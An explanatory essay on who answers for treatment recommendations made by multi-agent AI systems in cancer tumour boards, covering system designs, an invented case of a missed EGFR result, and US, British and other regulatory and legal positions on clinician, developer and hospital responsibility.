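# Accountability for clinical recommendations made by several AI agents: who approves them and how their reasoning is checked

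## How several AI agents produce one recommendation, and where a person approves it

A multi-agent clinical system is software in which several language models work on one patient's record and produce a single result, usually a case summary or a treatment recommendation. A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search function for hospital records. Another component, the orchestrator, controls when each agent runs and combines their outputs. The best-known examples come from cancer care, where a meeting of specialists called a tumour board already recommends treatment for individual patients. The agents have roles similar to those of the specialists.

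*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that most of the research still takes place on benchmarks and in controlled tests. The survey counted a system as an agent if it looped through several steps, called outside tools, kept a memory across steps, or coordinated several roles. A chatbot that only answered medical questions did not qualify.

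Some hospitals nevertheless want to use these systems in real meetings, where a wrong recommendation could keep a patient from getting the right drug. Views differ on who should answer for that mistake. One holds the clinician who signed the recommendation responsible. Another says the companies that built the system and the hospital that installed it should bear more of the responsibility. A third ties responsibility to how much the system does without a person. All three views make assumptions about what the approving clinician could see and change, which depends on how the system produces the recommendation.

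### A board whose members are all human

The US National Cancer Institute defines a tumour board review as a way of planning treatment in which doctors from different specialties discuss a patient's condition and options (quoted in *Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings*). British hospitals call this a multidisciplinary team meeting, or MDT. The core members are usually a surgeon, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist, according to *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment*.

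Most of the work happens before the meeting. Radiologists spend a mean of 81.7 minutes preparing and pathologists 144, according to a study that Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025) cite in *Demo*. A Cancer Research UK review, which the University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* summarises, found that teams often have less than two minutes to discuss each patient and postpone 7% of cases because information is missing.

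The board makes a recommendation, and the treating clinician decides with the patient. The clearest statement of who is responsible for what comes from Australia, where clinicians had told a national forum that they were confused about this. *Medicolegal implications of a multidisciplinary approach to cancer care* (Evans, Zorbas and colleagues, 2008) reports the consensus of a 2007 workshop of clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and patient representatives. Mark Sidhom, who co-wrote the paper, had also written the 2006 *Lancet Oncology* article on the legal implications of group decisions in oncology with M. G. Poulsen.

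Under that consensus, the treating clinician must make sure the meeting has all the relevant and accurate information about the patient. Afterwards, the clinician takes the recommendation to the patient, explains the risks and alternatives, and does not start treatment until the patient agrees. The specialists who contribute to the recommendation share responsibility for it, each within their own expertise, and could be liable if the patient sues. Observers share no responsibility. If a member disagrees, the disagreement goes into the treatment plan and the patient hears about it. Spanish lung cancer boards work in much the same way. *Quality indicators and excellence requirements for a multidisciplinary lung cancer tumor board* states that the responsible physician should inform the patient and that the minutes should list who attended and what they decided.

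Treating clinicians make the final decision, and they do not always follow a tumor board's recommendation. *Impact of GI Tumor Board on Patient Management and Adherence to Guidelines* cites a study in which clinicians fully carried out the board's recommendation in 72% of cases. Reasons for departing from it included patients being, or becoming, too frail. *The data scientist as a mainstay of the tumor board* puts the figure at close to 90% for a thoracic board in Munich. These figures come from individual boards and should not be averaged, but they do show that treating clinicians use the freedom the consensus gives them.

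When something goes wrong, courts consider the liability of individuals and institutions. A board cannot be sued because, unlike a company, it is not a legal person. Evans and colleagues knew of no case, in Australia or elsewhere, in which a patient had sued a team as such for negligence. Fifteen years later, Gardner and Wang, in *Medicolegal issues associated with multidisciplinary teams*, still described the legal risks of taking part in a team as theoretical and not conclusively tested in court.

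Lawyers therefore have to argue from similar cases. Gardner and Wang cite a 1980 New South Wales judgment in which an orthopaedic surgeon had asked a neurosurgeon for a second opinion on a patient with a spinal condition. Because treatment had already begun, the neurosurgeon put off seeing her until later in her stay, and by then she was paraplegic. The court held that he owed her a duty of care even though he had not examined her, because he knew that the danger to her spinal cord depended partly on his advice. A specialist who speaks in a tumour board about a patient in another hospital is in a similar position, and perhaps one who stays silent is too. Gardner and Wang think a lawyer could argue that everyone present supported the plan unless their dissent or abstention was recorded. *Can liability rules keep pace with best practice?* adds a point from Sidhom and Poulsen that the meeting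 does not decide by majority vote. A member who lacks the information to form an opinion should tell the others.

Evans and colleagues thought that most harm and most claims involving human boards would arise either because the board received inadequate or incorrect information or because someone communicated its plan wrongly afterwards. Gardner and Wang also put incorrect or incomplete information first in their list of failures. The new systems automate the work of supplying this information.

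### From the patient's record to a message in Teams

Two designs show what the automation involves. Microsoft released the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator in May 2025 as a code sample that hospitals and developers can adapt. A University of Oxford team led by Andrew Soltan, an oncologist and engineer, developed TrustedMDT. The Oxford team built its own agents and uses Microsoft's orchestrator to bring them into Microsoft Teams, the chat and video software its hospital already uses for meetings.

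*Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* (Gu, Mandel and Wei, 2025) compares the arrangement to a structured group chat with a moderator. Each agent has instructions, which guide its output, and a short description, which the orchestrator uses to decide when to call on it. The order is not fixed. The orchestrator may call one agent for a simple request and several in turn for a complicated case.

1. Record extraction. The software first has to reach the patient's data, and Microsoft describes two routes: directly from the electronic health record, or through a data platform on which the hospital has already brought its records together. The history agent then pulls out the facts that matter in oncology (tumour site, tissue type, stage, biomarkers, past treatment) and arranges them in a timeline with citations to the source notes. It does this, as Blondeel and colleagues explain, by running a series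 of prompt templates over unstructured clinical text. Oxford's equivalent covers radiology, pathology and biomarker tests.

2. Staging. A second agent works out how far the cancer has spread, using the rules of the American Joint Committee on Cancer. Oxford's agent also follows the matching international standard.

3. Guideline matching. A third agent takes the facts and the stage and looks for the treatment that published guidelines recommend. Microsoft's version uses those of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). TrustedMDT, according to the University of Oxford's *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*, uses NCCN's together with those of the European Society for Medical Oncology, and drafts a treatment recommendation from them. Other agents can join in at this stage. Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration*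 lists agents for radiology images, clinical trials and medical literature, and a pathology agent from another company, Paige.

4. Synthesis. The orchestrator keeps the shared context, combines the outputs and resolves conflicts between them. A report agent writes the result up.

5. Delivery. The text arrives in a Teams conversation, or as a Word or PowerPoint file for the meeting. Clinicians can put questions to the orchestrator or to a single agent in the same thread.

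TrustedMDT adds another level, with each of its three main agents containing a team of sub-agents that have their own data and tools. Soltan argues that this design forces the system to work through the guideline and cross-check its output against the patient's history, which makes it less likely to guess.

In a human board, the chair sums up and asks for final comments, and any disagreement is recorded in writing. In Gu and colleagues' design, the orchestrator resolves conflicting outputs, so a clinician who reads only the final report may never learn that two agents produced different answers unless the hospital sets the system up to show it. The records needed to show it do exist. Blondeel and colleagues describe an auditable trail of intermediate results, and Qiu, Schettini and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Multi-Agent Systems in Clinical Settings*, explain that the software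 saves a chat session automatically when a user closes it with a particular command. Such a log of what each agent received, wrote and did is called a trace.

Microsoft's engineers know that an error in the first step can affect every later step. Gu and colleagues list this among the new problems that come with using several agents, and they propose checkpoints to verify the output of key agents before the others use it. They do not specify whether a person or a program does the verifying. This is a large omission for the question of responsibility, because a checkpoint run by a program adds more software without adding a person's approval.

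As described, neither system is in routine use for treatment decisions. Microsoft offers its orchestrator for research and development only, and says nobody has established how well it performs in diagnosis or treatment. Blondeel and colleagues have so far tested the history agent on its own. Oxford's approved study begins with anonymous past cases and moves on to simulated meetings with clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals. Simpler tools have gone further at Stanford Health Care, which sees 4,000 tumour board patients a year. Its chief information officer, Mike Pfeffer, told Microsoft that clinicians there already use language-model summaries in tumour board meetings.

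### Recommending, authorising and executing

Recommendation, authorisation and execution are separate acts. A recommendation is a text that proposes a treatment. In authorisation, or sign-off, a named clinician, with the patient's agreement, accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation and records the decision. Execution follows, when someone enters the order, a pharmacist prepares the drug and a nurse gives it.

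Microsoft's and Oxford's systems both stop at the recommendation, and Soltan describes the human as the final decision-maker. A hospital could configure them differently, though. Microsoft's orchestrator accepts any approved agent with a suitable software connection. If a hospital added one that could write to its prescribing system, a draft order could appear in the same chat as the recommendation, needing only a click, so authorising the recommendation and executing it would be almost a single step.

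A person can step in at several places along this route, and the places are not equally useful.

The earliest point at which a person can approve the work is each agent's output. *Within the MDT Room* (2026) presents MDTRoom, a prototype built around this idea. A language model first breaks the case description into separate items such as symptoms, laboratory results and imaging. The clinician can revise, delete or add items before any agent starts work, and then picks which specialist agents will take part. During the agents' debate, one view keeps the patient's data on screen and another shows where each agent's opinion changed in each round. An error that a clinician corrects here never reaches the later steps. However, this checking takes time, and tumour boards have little to spare. Missing items are also harder to catch than wrong ones, because they are not on the screen and the clinician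 has to remember them or find them in the original file.

The next place a person can approve the recommendation is the final text, which is what most people mean by a human in the loop. The clinician reads one document with a conclusion and citations, can ask the agents questions about it, and signs it or declines to. This is much quicker, but the citations lead only to documents the system used, so they don't help the clinician find documents the system never opened.

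The last place a person can approve the recommendation is the order, where a prescriber or pharmacist sees a drug, a dose and a diagnosis. They can catch a dose that is too high or a drug that does not suit the diagnosis, but they cannot see most of the reasoning behind the recommendation.

### An invented case

The following patient is invented, and so is the hospital's installation. The steps follow the designs above.

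A 61-year-old woman has unresectable stage III non-small-cell lung cancer, meaning that surgeons cannot remove the tumour. She has just finished chemotherapy and radiation. Some months ago, another hospital tested her biopsy and found a mutation in EGFR, the gene for a receptor that drives cell growth. The report reached her current hospital as a scanned document, and a clerk filed it under outside documents. This example assumes that the current guideline favours osimertinib, a drug that blocks the mutated receptor, for patients like her, and durvalumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack the tumour, for patients without the mutation. The other details of the two drugs do not matter here, only that the missing mutation result changes her treatment.

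The history agent processes only text, and the scan is an image with no text in it. As a result, the agent's timeline omits EGFR, though every line in it is accurate.

The mutation plays no part in staging, so the staging agent correctly returns stage III. The timeline describes a stage III patient who has had chemoradiation and has no listed mutation, and the guideline agent correctly matches that patient to durvalumab. The radiology agent finds no sign that the tumour has grown, and the trials agent finds no suitable trial. The report agent writes that the findings support durvalumab and that no agent raised an objection. All five agents relied on the same timeline, so their agreement is no evidence about whether the patient has the mutation.

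The board spends two minutes on her case, and nobody asks about EGFR. Her oncologist reads the report, checks two of the citations and finds both accurate, discusses durvalumab with the patient, and signs. Eight months later, a second oncologist opens a scan showing that the cancer has spread.

Soltan's cross-check against the patient's history would not have helped here, because the history itself was wrong. A small change to the first agent's instructions might have helped. If they had required a line for every standard biomarker, the timeline would have included "EGFR: no result found", and most lung oncologists would have stopped to question it. Many would have asked for the result even without that line, which is the best argument for holding the signing clinician responsible.

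Everyone in the table below was involved in the error. The first three are usually called developers because they build the models, the agents or the orchestrator. The hospital is usually called the deployer because it installs, configures and runs the system.

| Party | What it did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trained the general-purpose language model on which the agents run | Little about this patient; it could have published how the model behaves when a record is incomplete |
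| Agent builder | Wrote the history agent's instructions and chose which file types it opens | Made the agent list unread files and missing biomarkers |
| Orchestrator vendor | Supplied the routing, the shared context and the checkpoints | Added a checkpoint that compares the files in the record with the files used |
| Hospital | Connected the record system, stored the scan as an image, and put the only approval at the final text | Converted scans to text, tested the system on transferred patients, allowed more time for review |
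| Board members | Discussed the summary and raised no objection | Asked for the EGFR result |
| Signing clinician | Accepted the recommendation and ordered the drug | Opened the outside documents |

In a real project, the roles in these rows can overlap. Oxford's researchers wrote TrustedMDT's agents. Microsoft supplies the orchestrator and contributed computing and data labelling, but has no part in designing or running the pilot. Oxford University Hospitals is the deployer, and Soltan, who led the design, also works there as an oncology registrar.

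### Accountability and liability

The parties in the table can have two different duties, accountability and liability. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to the patient, an employer or a professional regulator, and to bear its consequences. Liability is the narrower, legal duty to compensate someone for harm. If the oncologist did everything a reasonably competent colleague would have done, she has met the legal standard of care and owes no damages for negligence, but the patient can still expect her to explain what happened. A software company might settle a claim without explaining anything.

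With many contributors, accountability suffers because no one has the whole explanation. The oncologist knows why she accepted the report but not why it didn't mention EGFR. The agent builder could find that out from the trace, if the hospital kept one, but has never heard of the patient and may have no right to see her data. The model maker knows neither reason. Evans and colleagues wanted boards to record the name and discipline of everyone who contributed to each decision, so that there would be someone to ask. The matching entry for an agent would have to give its model and version, its instructions, and the files it opened. Even a complete entry would identify only software, so a person or company would still have to take responsibility for it.

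Liability is also hard to establish, for a different reason. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that a particular defendant owed her a duty, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. Each party in the invented case has a plausible defence. The hospital expected a history agent to report the files it could not process. The agent builder expected hospitals to supply readable text. The vendor expected a doctor to check the output, and the doctor expected a tool for summarising records to have covered the record. Each expectation sounds reasonable on its own, but together they meant that nobody opened the scan. The patient would also have to prove that osimertinib would have served her better, and each defendant could add that somebody else's check should have caught the mistake. Product liability, which makes producers pay for harm from defective products, often without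 proof of fault, would spare her some of this, but she would still have to show which product was defective.

Microsoft's terms for the orchestrator, to which the patient is not a party, put "sole responsibility and liability" for any use on the user. This includes checking the outputs and obtaining any necessary regulatory clearance.

The rules for human boards do not fully fit AI agents either. Making members responsible "each within their own expertise" works when the pathologist is a person with a licence and an insurer. A staging agent has neither, so somebody else must take its share of the responsibility. The rule that the treating clinician must make sure the board has every relevant fact is almost too easy to apply, because it makes her responsible for the missing EGFR result no matter who or what compiled the timeline. But the workshop wrote that rule in 2007 for clinicians who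 put the file together themselves or had colleagues do it.

There is some precedent for looking beyond the doctor who saw the patient. *Legal medicine implications of a multidisciplinary approach to managing Traumatic Encephalopathy Syndrome* recounts *Young v Central Australian Aboriginal Congress*, a case about a young man who came to a multidisciplinary clinic with crushing chest pain. His doctor referred him to a cardiologist, but he missed the appointment. He returned to the clinic several times without anyone pursuing the matter, and died of a heart attack some months later. The clinic's system for following up serious cases had failed. The court attributed the negligence to the physician in charge of the clinic, whose job it was to follow up missed appointments, and not to the referring doctor. A system that combines one company's model, another's orchestrator, a university's agents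 and a hospital's record store may have no identifiable person in charge, as the clinic did, unless the hospital appoints someone before the system goes live.

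## The view that the clinician who signs is responsible

When nobody is in charge of the whole system, the quickest way to find someone accountable for its recommendation is to check who signed it. On this view, an oncologist who accepts the agents' proposal is as responsible for it as if she had worked it out from the patient's file herself.

The reasons for holding the signing clinician responsible are mostly practical. She has a licence that a regulator can suspend, which a staging agent does not. She also knows the patient. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in an AMA statement that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". She can refuse a recommendation, too. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*, a proposal for software that helps choose medicines,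 leaves doctors and pharmacists full authority to accept, change or reject the software's recommendations. Finally, a patient who wants to know what went wrong can ask one person instead of six parties who each know part of the answer.

Xu and colleagues write that clinical systems need transparency and human oversight so that clinicians can review the output and keep final authority. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* that an AI output has no clinical authority of its own and cannot commit a patient to anything. Tomlin (2023) puts the view most bluntly in *The Doctor Is Still the Boss in the AI Era*, an article for the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles: "Clinicians should always maintain liability for their tools, intelligent or not."

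### What medical regulators expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) brings together the 70 boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. Payne's *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (2024) reports that this applies even if the hospital supplied the software. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) likewise applies its expectations to doctors "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice".

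Jurisdiction is part of the explanation. State boards regulate doctors and, as the FSMB acknowledges, have no power over software companies, so a board can hold only the doctor to account for a bad recommendation. This limit on the boards' powers doesn't settle whether someone else was also at fault.

The FSMB asks for more than a signature. A doctor who follows AI advice should be able to explain why, and one who simply carries it out may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice should record the reason, which should generally be that following it would have meant substandard care. The FSMB would let doctors use algorithms that are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but it expects a "reasonable interpretation" of how the software reached its output. It also wants hospitals to give doctors training and performance reports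 on the tools they select, and developers to build tools that medical boards can audit.

In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors, divides responsibility more explicitly. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. The GMC expects developers, employers or doctors who created, tested or updated the technology to remain responsible for that work. In the invented case, the oncologist would be responsible for ordering durvalumab, and the builder of the history agent would be responsible for its skipping a scanned file, although the GMC has no power to discipline a software company.

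Regulators in other countries also hold the doctor responsible. Ireland's Medical Council took this position in a 2025 paper, according to The Irish Times' *AI use by doctors brings ‘significant’ challenges, says Medical Council* (2025), and the Medical Council of New Zealand does so in *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators, describes the guidance available to professionals who use AI as limited. It still lists as an open question who is responsible when a wrong recommendation harms someone. The FSMB is returning to the subject and has announced a workgroup on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician (FSMB, 2026).

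### The negligence test and four situations

A negligence claim requires both a lapse from the standard of care and an injury that the lapse caused. A bad outcome alone therefore does not prove negligence, and a careless doctor whose patient is unharmed owes no damages, though a medical board may still discipline her.

W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for AI advice in a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. There are eight possible cases, depending on whether the advice matches standard care, whether it turns out to be right, and whether the doctor follows it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises their conclusion that a doctor faces liability only if she departs from the standard of care and an injury results. The table applies that rule to all eight cases, assuming for simplicity that the doctor chooses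 between two treatments and the wrong one injures the patient.

| What the doctor did | The advice matched standard care | The advice departed from standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |
| Followed wrong advice | Injury, but probably not liable | Injury, and probably liable |
| Rejected right advice | Injury, and probably liable | Injury, but probably not liable |
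| Rejected wrong advice | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |

The doctor is probably liable in the two of the eight scenarios where she gave non-standard treatment that hurt the patient, whatever the software advised. Price and his colleagues therefore thought doctors were legally safest using AI as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions they were already making.

Courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice, HealthExec reported. As of 2024, no court had ruled directly on either question. American law also tends to protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of colleagues, so doctors who prefer to work without AI should be safe from liability for that choice for some time. If relying on AI becomes standard care, it will probably do so for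 one tool in one specialty at a time.

Tumour-board systems mostly fall in the left-hand column because a guideline agent is designed to find standard care. Accepting its recommendation is therefore usually legally safer than rejecting it. An oncologist can still depart from the guideline for a good reason, such as the patient's frailty, but she would be wise to record that reason. Negligence law thus makes it slightly harder to refuse a recommendation than to sign it, even though the right to refuse is central to this view of responsibility.

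The invented case fits neither column of the table. Durvalumab was standard care for the patient described in the timeline, but not for the actual patient, who had an EGFR mutation. The table covers a doctor who has the facts right and is unsure only about the treatment. Here the doctor had the facts wrong, so a court would have to decide whether a reasonably competent lung oncologist would have looked for an EGFR result before choosing a drug. Many would ask for it unprompted, so the court could well find that she was negligent, however good the report looked.

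Malpractice insurers also treat the clinician as responsible. Medical Protection, which defends British doctors, tells its members that they remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI tools. It also advises hospital doctors to check with the state indemnity schemes that usually cover them. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, carries medicolegal advice about a fictional doctor who may be liable if he acts on inaccurate advice from a decision-support system. Price and his colleagues suggested that doctors ask their insurers whether they cover care that relies on AI in the same way as other care, and whether this changes when the software gives little or no reasoning.

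### How US device law relies on the clinician's review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
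2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the intention is not for her to rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation. This non-binding guidance, issued on 29 January, replaced a version from earlier that month. Software previously had to offer a list of treatments to be exempt, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A guideline agent that recommends only durvalumab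 to a tumour board could therefore escape device regulation.

The first criterion can treat agents in the same system differently. An agent that analyses CT images is a device, while one that summarises the radiologist's written report may be exempt. A similar distinction applies to genetic data. Software that recommends drugs from a file of sequencing variants is a device, but the FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that lists the approved drugs for non-small-cell lung cancer after a clinician enters the result of an authorised EGFR test.

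Under the fourth criterion, the law relies on the person who signs. Exempt software does not need FDA clearance because a professional is assumed to be able to check each recommendation herself. If she can't or doesn't, a recommendation may reach the patient without any outside check. The criterion also concerns the software's intended purpose, so a product might meet it even if busy oncologists rely almost entirely on its output. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, which could reveal such reliance.

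It advises developers to meet the criterion by identifying the information the software needs, explaining in plain language how they built and validated the software, and describing the data and study results behind it. For each patient, the output should show what is known and unknown, including missing or corrupted data. A history agent built on this advice would have printed the line that the invented patient needed, "EGFR: no result found".

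Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Choosing a lung cancer drug is rarely that urgent, but the FDA assumes in its examples of exempt software that the user has enough time and training. A board that discusses a patient for two minutes does not have enough time, so the treating clinician would have to do the review before or after the meeting.

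### When the basis is a long exchange between agents

The FDA's examples include software that matches a diagnosis to a guideline or searches a database of studies. None involves several agents that pass text to one another, so developers have to work out for themselves what "the basis" of a recommendation from such a system is.

It could mean the medical basis, which is the facts about the patient and the guideline rule that leads from them to the drug. The oncologist could then ignore what the agents wrote to each other. She would open the pathology report, check the stage, look up the guideline and see whether she reached the same answer. This would be an independent review, and it would give her the rationale that the FSMB expects. It would also repeat much of the preparation that the hospital installed the system to avoid.

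The basis could also include the exchange between the agents, because the way the orchestrator settled a conflict between two of them may have decided the result. The trace should show this, but few oncologists have time to read a whole trace, and the FDA advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first. Even reading the whole trace might not help. In the invented case, the oncologist could study every message between the five agents and find no contradiction, because they all used the same incomplete timeline. A summary would be quicker to read, but if another language model wrote it, somebody would have to check the summary too.

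A one-page summary would give the clinician a more useful basis for signing. It would link each fact that determined the treatment to its source document and identify the guideline version and the rule that the patient matched. It would also list expected results that were missing, files the system could not open, and any disagreements between agents, including how and why the orchestrator resolved them. The page could link to the full trace.

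*From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, calls for oversight that is "active, not symbolic". It argues that final authority is not enough if the clinician cannot see the model's uncertainty, its training context, its performance in different groups of patients, or the reasons for its recommendations. Some of this information is about the software in general, so a hospital could assess performance across patient groups before installing the system and give its doctors the results, instead of expecting each oncologist to do the assessment between appointments.

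### What the sign-off should record

A click on "approve" records a name and a time. It does not show whether the person exercised any judgement. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review about consent to surgery, recommends that the record identify the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and her interpretation of it. Combined with the FSMB's demand for a rationale and the page described above, a useful record for the invented patient might look like this, had her oncologist found the scan in time:

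| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Output reviewed | Recommendation for durvalumab, with the date and the versions of the models and agents |
| Sources opened | Pathology report, latest CT report, outside documents |
| Gaps | No EGFR result in the timeline; one scanned file unread by the history agent |
| Disagreement between agents | None; all used the same timeline |
| Decision | Changed to osimertinib |
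| Reason | Outside biopsy report shows an EGFR mutation |
| Second reviewer | Pathologist, who confirmed the outside result |
| Patient | Heard how the team used AI and why the recommendation changed; agreed to osimertinib |

Pan and colleagues place treatment selection and chemotherapy dosing among the tasks that doctors should not delegate to AI. They want the doctor to attest explicitly to her decision, with a second review if the stakes are high or colleagues disagree. They would also design the free-text box to prompt for clinical detail, because a stock phrase such as "reviewed and agreed" proves very little. They propose this framework but present no trial of it.

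Doctors under pressure could fill in a longer form just as mechanically. The software could log which documents the oncologist opened, so that she did not have to list them. The log would not show whether she had read them properly, and it could become evidence against her if she had skipped one.

### What the patient should hear

The FSMB wants doctors to tell patients when and how they use AI, and to obtain consent before applying a tool to a patient's care, because the tool may take in the patient's data. For a tumour board, this probably means talking to the patient twice, once before the agents process her record ahead of the meeting and again when the clinician brings her the recommendation. The Medical Council of New Zealand asks for informed consent to AI only in specific situations. The GMC wants doctors to discuss the technology's uncertainties and limitations with patients, along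 with the other options.

For important treatment recommendations, Pan and colleagues would have the doctor tell the patient that AI supported the analysis, that the doctor reviewed the output in light of the patient's situation, that uncertainty or other interpretations remain, and that the patient may ask questions or, where law and ethics allow, decline the use of AI. In their sample wording, the doctor says that a tool "helped check part of the information", which would be misleading if agents had compiled the whole history and drafted the recommendation. The patient doesn't need to know how many agents there were, but she may well want to know whether a person has read her original records.

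The review on surgical consent recommends that patients be able to identify both the clinician and the institution responsible for the information used in their care. The FSMB requires the clinician to be able to explain the diagnosis and the options without the software's help.

### Blame without control

Many doctors object that signing makes them take the blame for AI without giving them control over it. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments from clinician-oriented Reddit forums, many of them about AI scribes, which write up consultations. One commenter warned that "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility". Another complained that productivity targets discourage proofreading, and a third commenter said they left most of the AI's assessments and plans unedited. Atiku and Olakotan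 conclude that the signature acts as a "legal shock absorber" for the institution. Other critics describe a similar idea as a "liability sink".

Anonymous comments cannot show how common these habits are. But a doctor who checks a scribe's note can at least compare it with their memory of the consultation, while an oncologist who checks a summary of ten years of records, some from other hospitals, has no such memory to use.

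*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British study that interviewed doctors, found that most participants thought clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility. But one doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers. Shefali Patil, a management professor quoted in Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors*, thinks that AI is "shifting liability onto physicians" who must interpret technology that even its creators cannot fully explain.

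Defenders of the view can answer that a doctor who cannot check a recommendation should not sign it, because approval from a doctor who would sign anything does nothing for the patient. The FSMB ties responsibility to the physician's choice to use AI, and the GMC tells doctors to raise concerns about any system that may put patients at risk. The oncologist can set the agents' report aside and work from the file, as she did before the hospital had the system.

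This works when the oncologist can tell that something is missing. In the hypothetical case she could not, because the report looked complete and the citations she checked were accurate. She could have refused to sign any summary that did not list its gaps. This rule is sensible but would be much more effective if the hospital made it a condition of buying the system than if each oncologist had to enforce it alone.

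The hospital also controls how hard it is to reject the agents' report. If it has cut staff time for preparing cases because the agents now do that work, an oncologist who rejects the report may have to prepare the case herself or postpone the patient's treatment. The FSMB's language about choosing to use AI fits a doctor who opens a tool on her own initiative, but it is less convincing when her employer has built the tool into the meeting and left no other way to prepare for it.

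## The view that developers and hospitals should carry more of the responsibility

People who want developers and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility argue that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. They start from facts like those in the invented case, where the oncologist did not choose the history agent, test it on scanned documents or decide that her hospital would stop preparing cases by hand. Legal economists have a similar idea, the "cheapest cost avoider", from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, that party has a reason to prevent it.

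A rough estimate shows how this applies to the missing EGFR result. If a careful oncologist needs five minutes to look through a patient's outside documents, a centre with 4,000 tumour board patients a year, as many as Stanford sees, would need about 330 hours a year for the task, and somebody would still skip a file on a busy day. The builder of the history agent could write an instruction to list missing biomarkers and unread files once, perhaps in an afternoon, for every hospital that uses the agent. Doctors would still have to chase the gaps, but only for patients who have them. So the principle puts much of the responsibility for this error on the builder. It puts some on the hospital too, because the hospital knew that it stored outside reports as images and the builder may not have.

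Under the same principle, responsibility sometimes falls on the doctor. For example, nobody is better placed than the treating oncologist to notice that a patient has become too frail for the recommended drug.

### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, set out its position in three steps in the autumn of 2026. The first was a non-binding framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions, published on 13 October. In it, the AMA advises health-care providers to assign accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

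In *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*, released on 29 October, the American Medical Association (AMA) announced an issue brief on liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that nobody should expect physicians to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The brief also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

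Then, on 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on what the association will lobby for. The table combines the accounts in Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

| Situation | What the AMA wants the law to do |
|---|---|
| A defective clinical AI product harms a patient | Hold the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable instead of the physician |
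| An organisation requires the use of a particular AI product, and the product's error harms a patient | Hold the responsible hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor liable |
| A physician uses an AI product as intended, and it injures a patient | Protect the physician from liability |
| A physician declines to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation | Protect the physician from liability |

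The AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The insurance matters to patients because a judgment against a small company with no money is worth very little.

An indemnification clause is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses. If a hospital signs one in a vendor's favour, a patient could win her case against the vendor and the hospital would end up paying. Changing who is liable to the patient would therefore achieve less than the AMA hopes if vendors could use these clauses to pass the bill back to hospitals. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021), writing in *The Milbank Quarterly*, view such clauses more favourably because the clauses let the parties agree how to divide liability before anyone sues. They add that the division would depend on negotiating and market power.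 A large hospital group might get an indemnity from a start-up, while a small hospital buying from one of the biggest technology companies probably would not.

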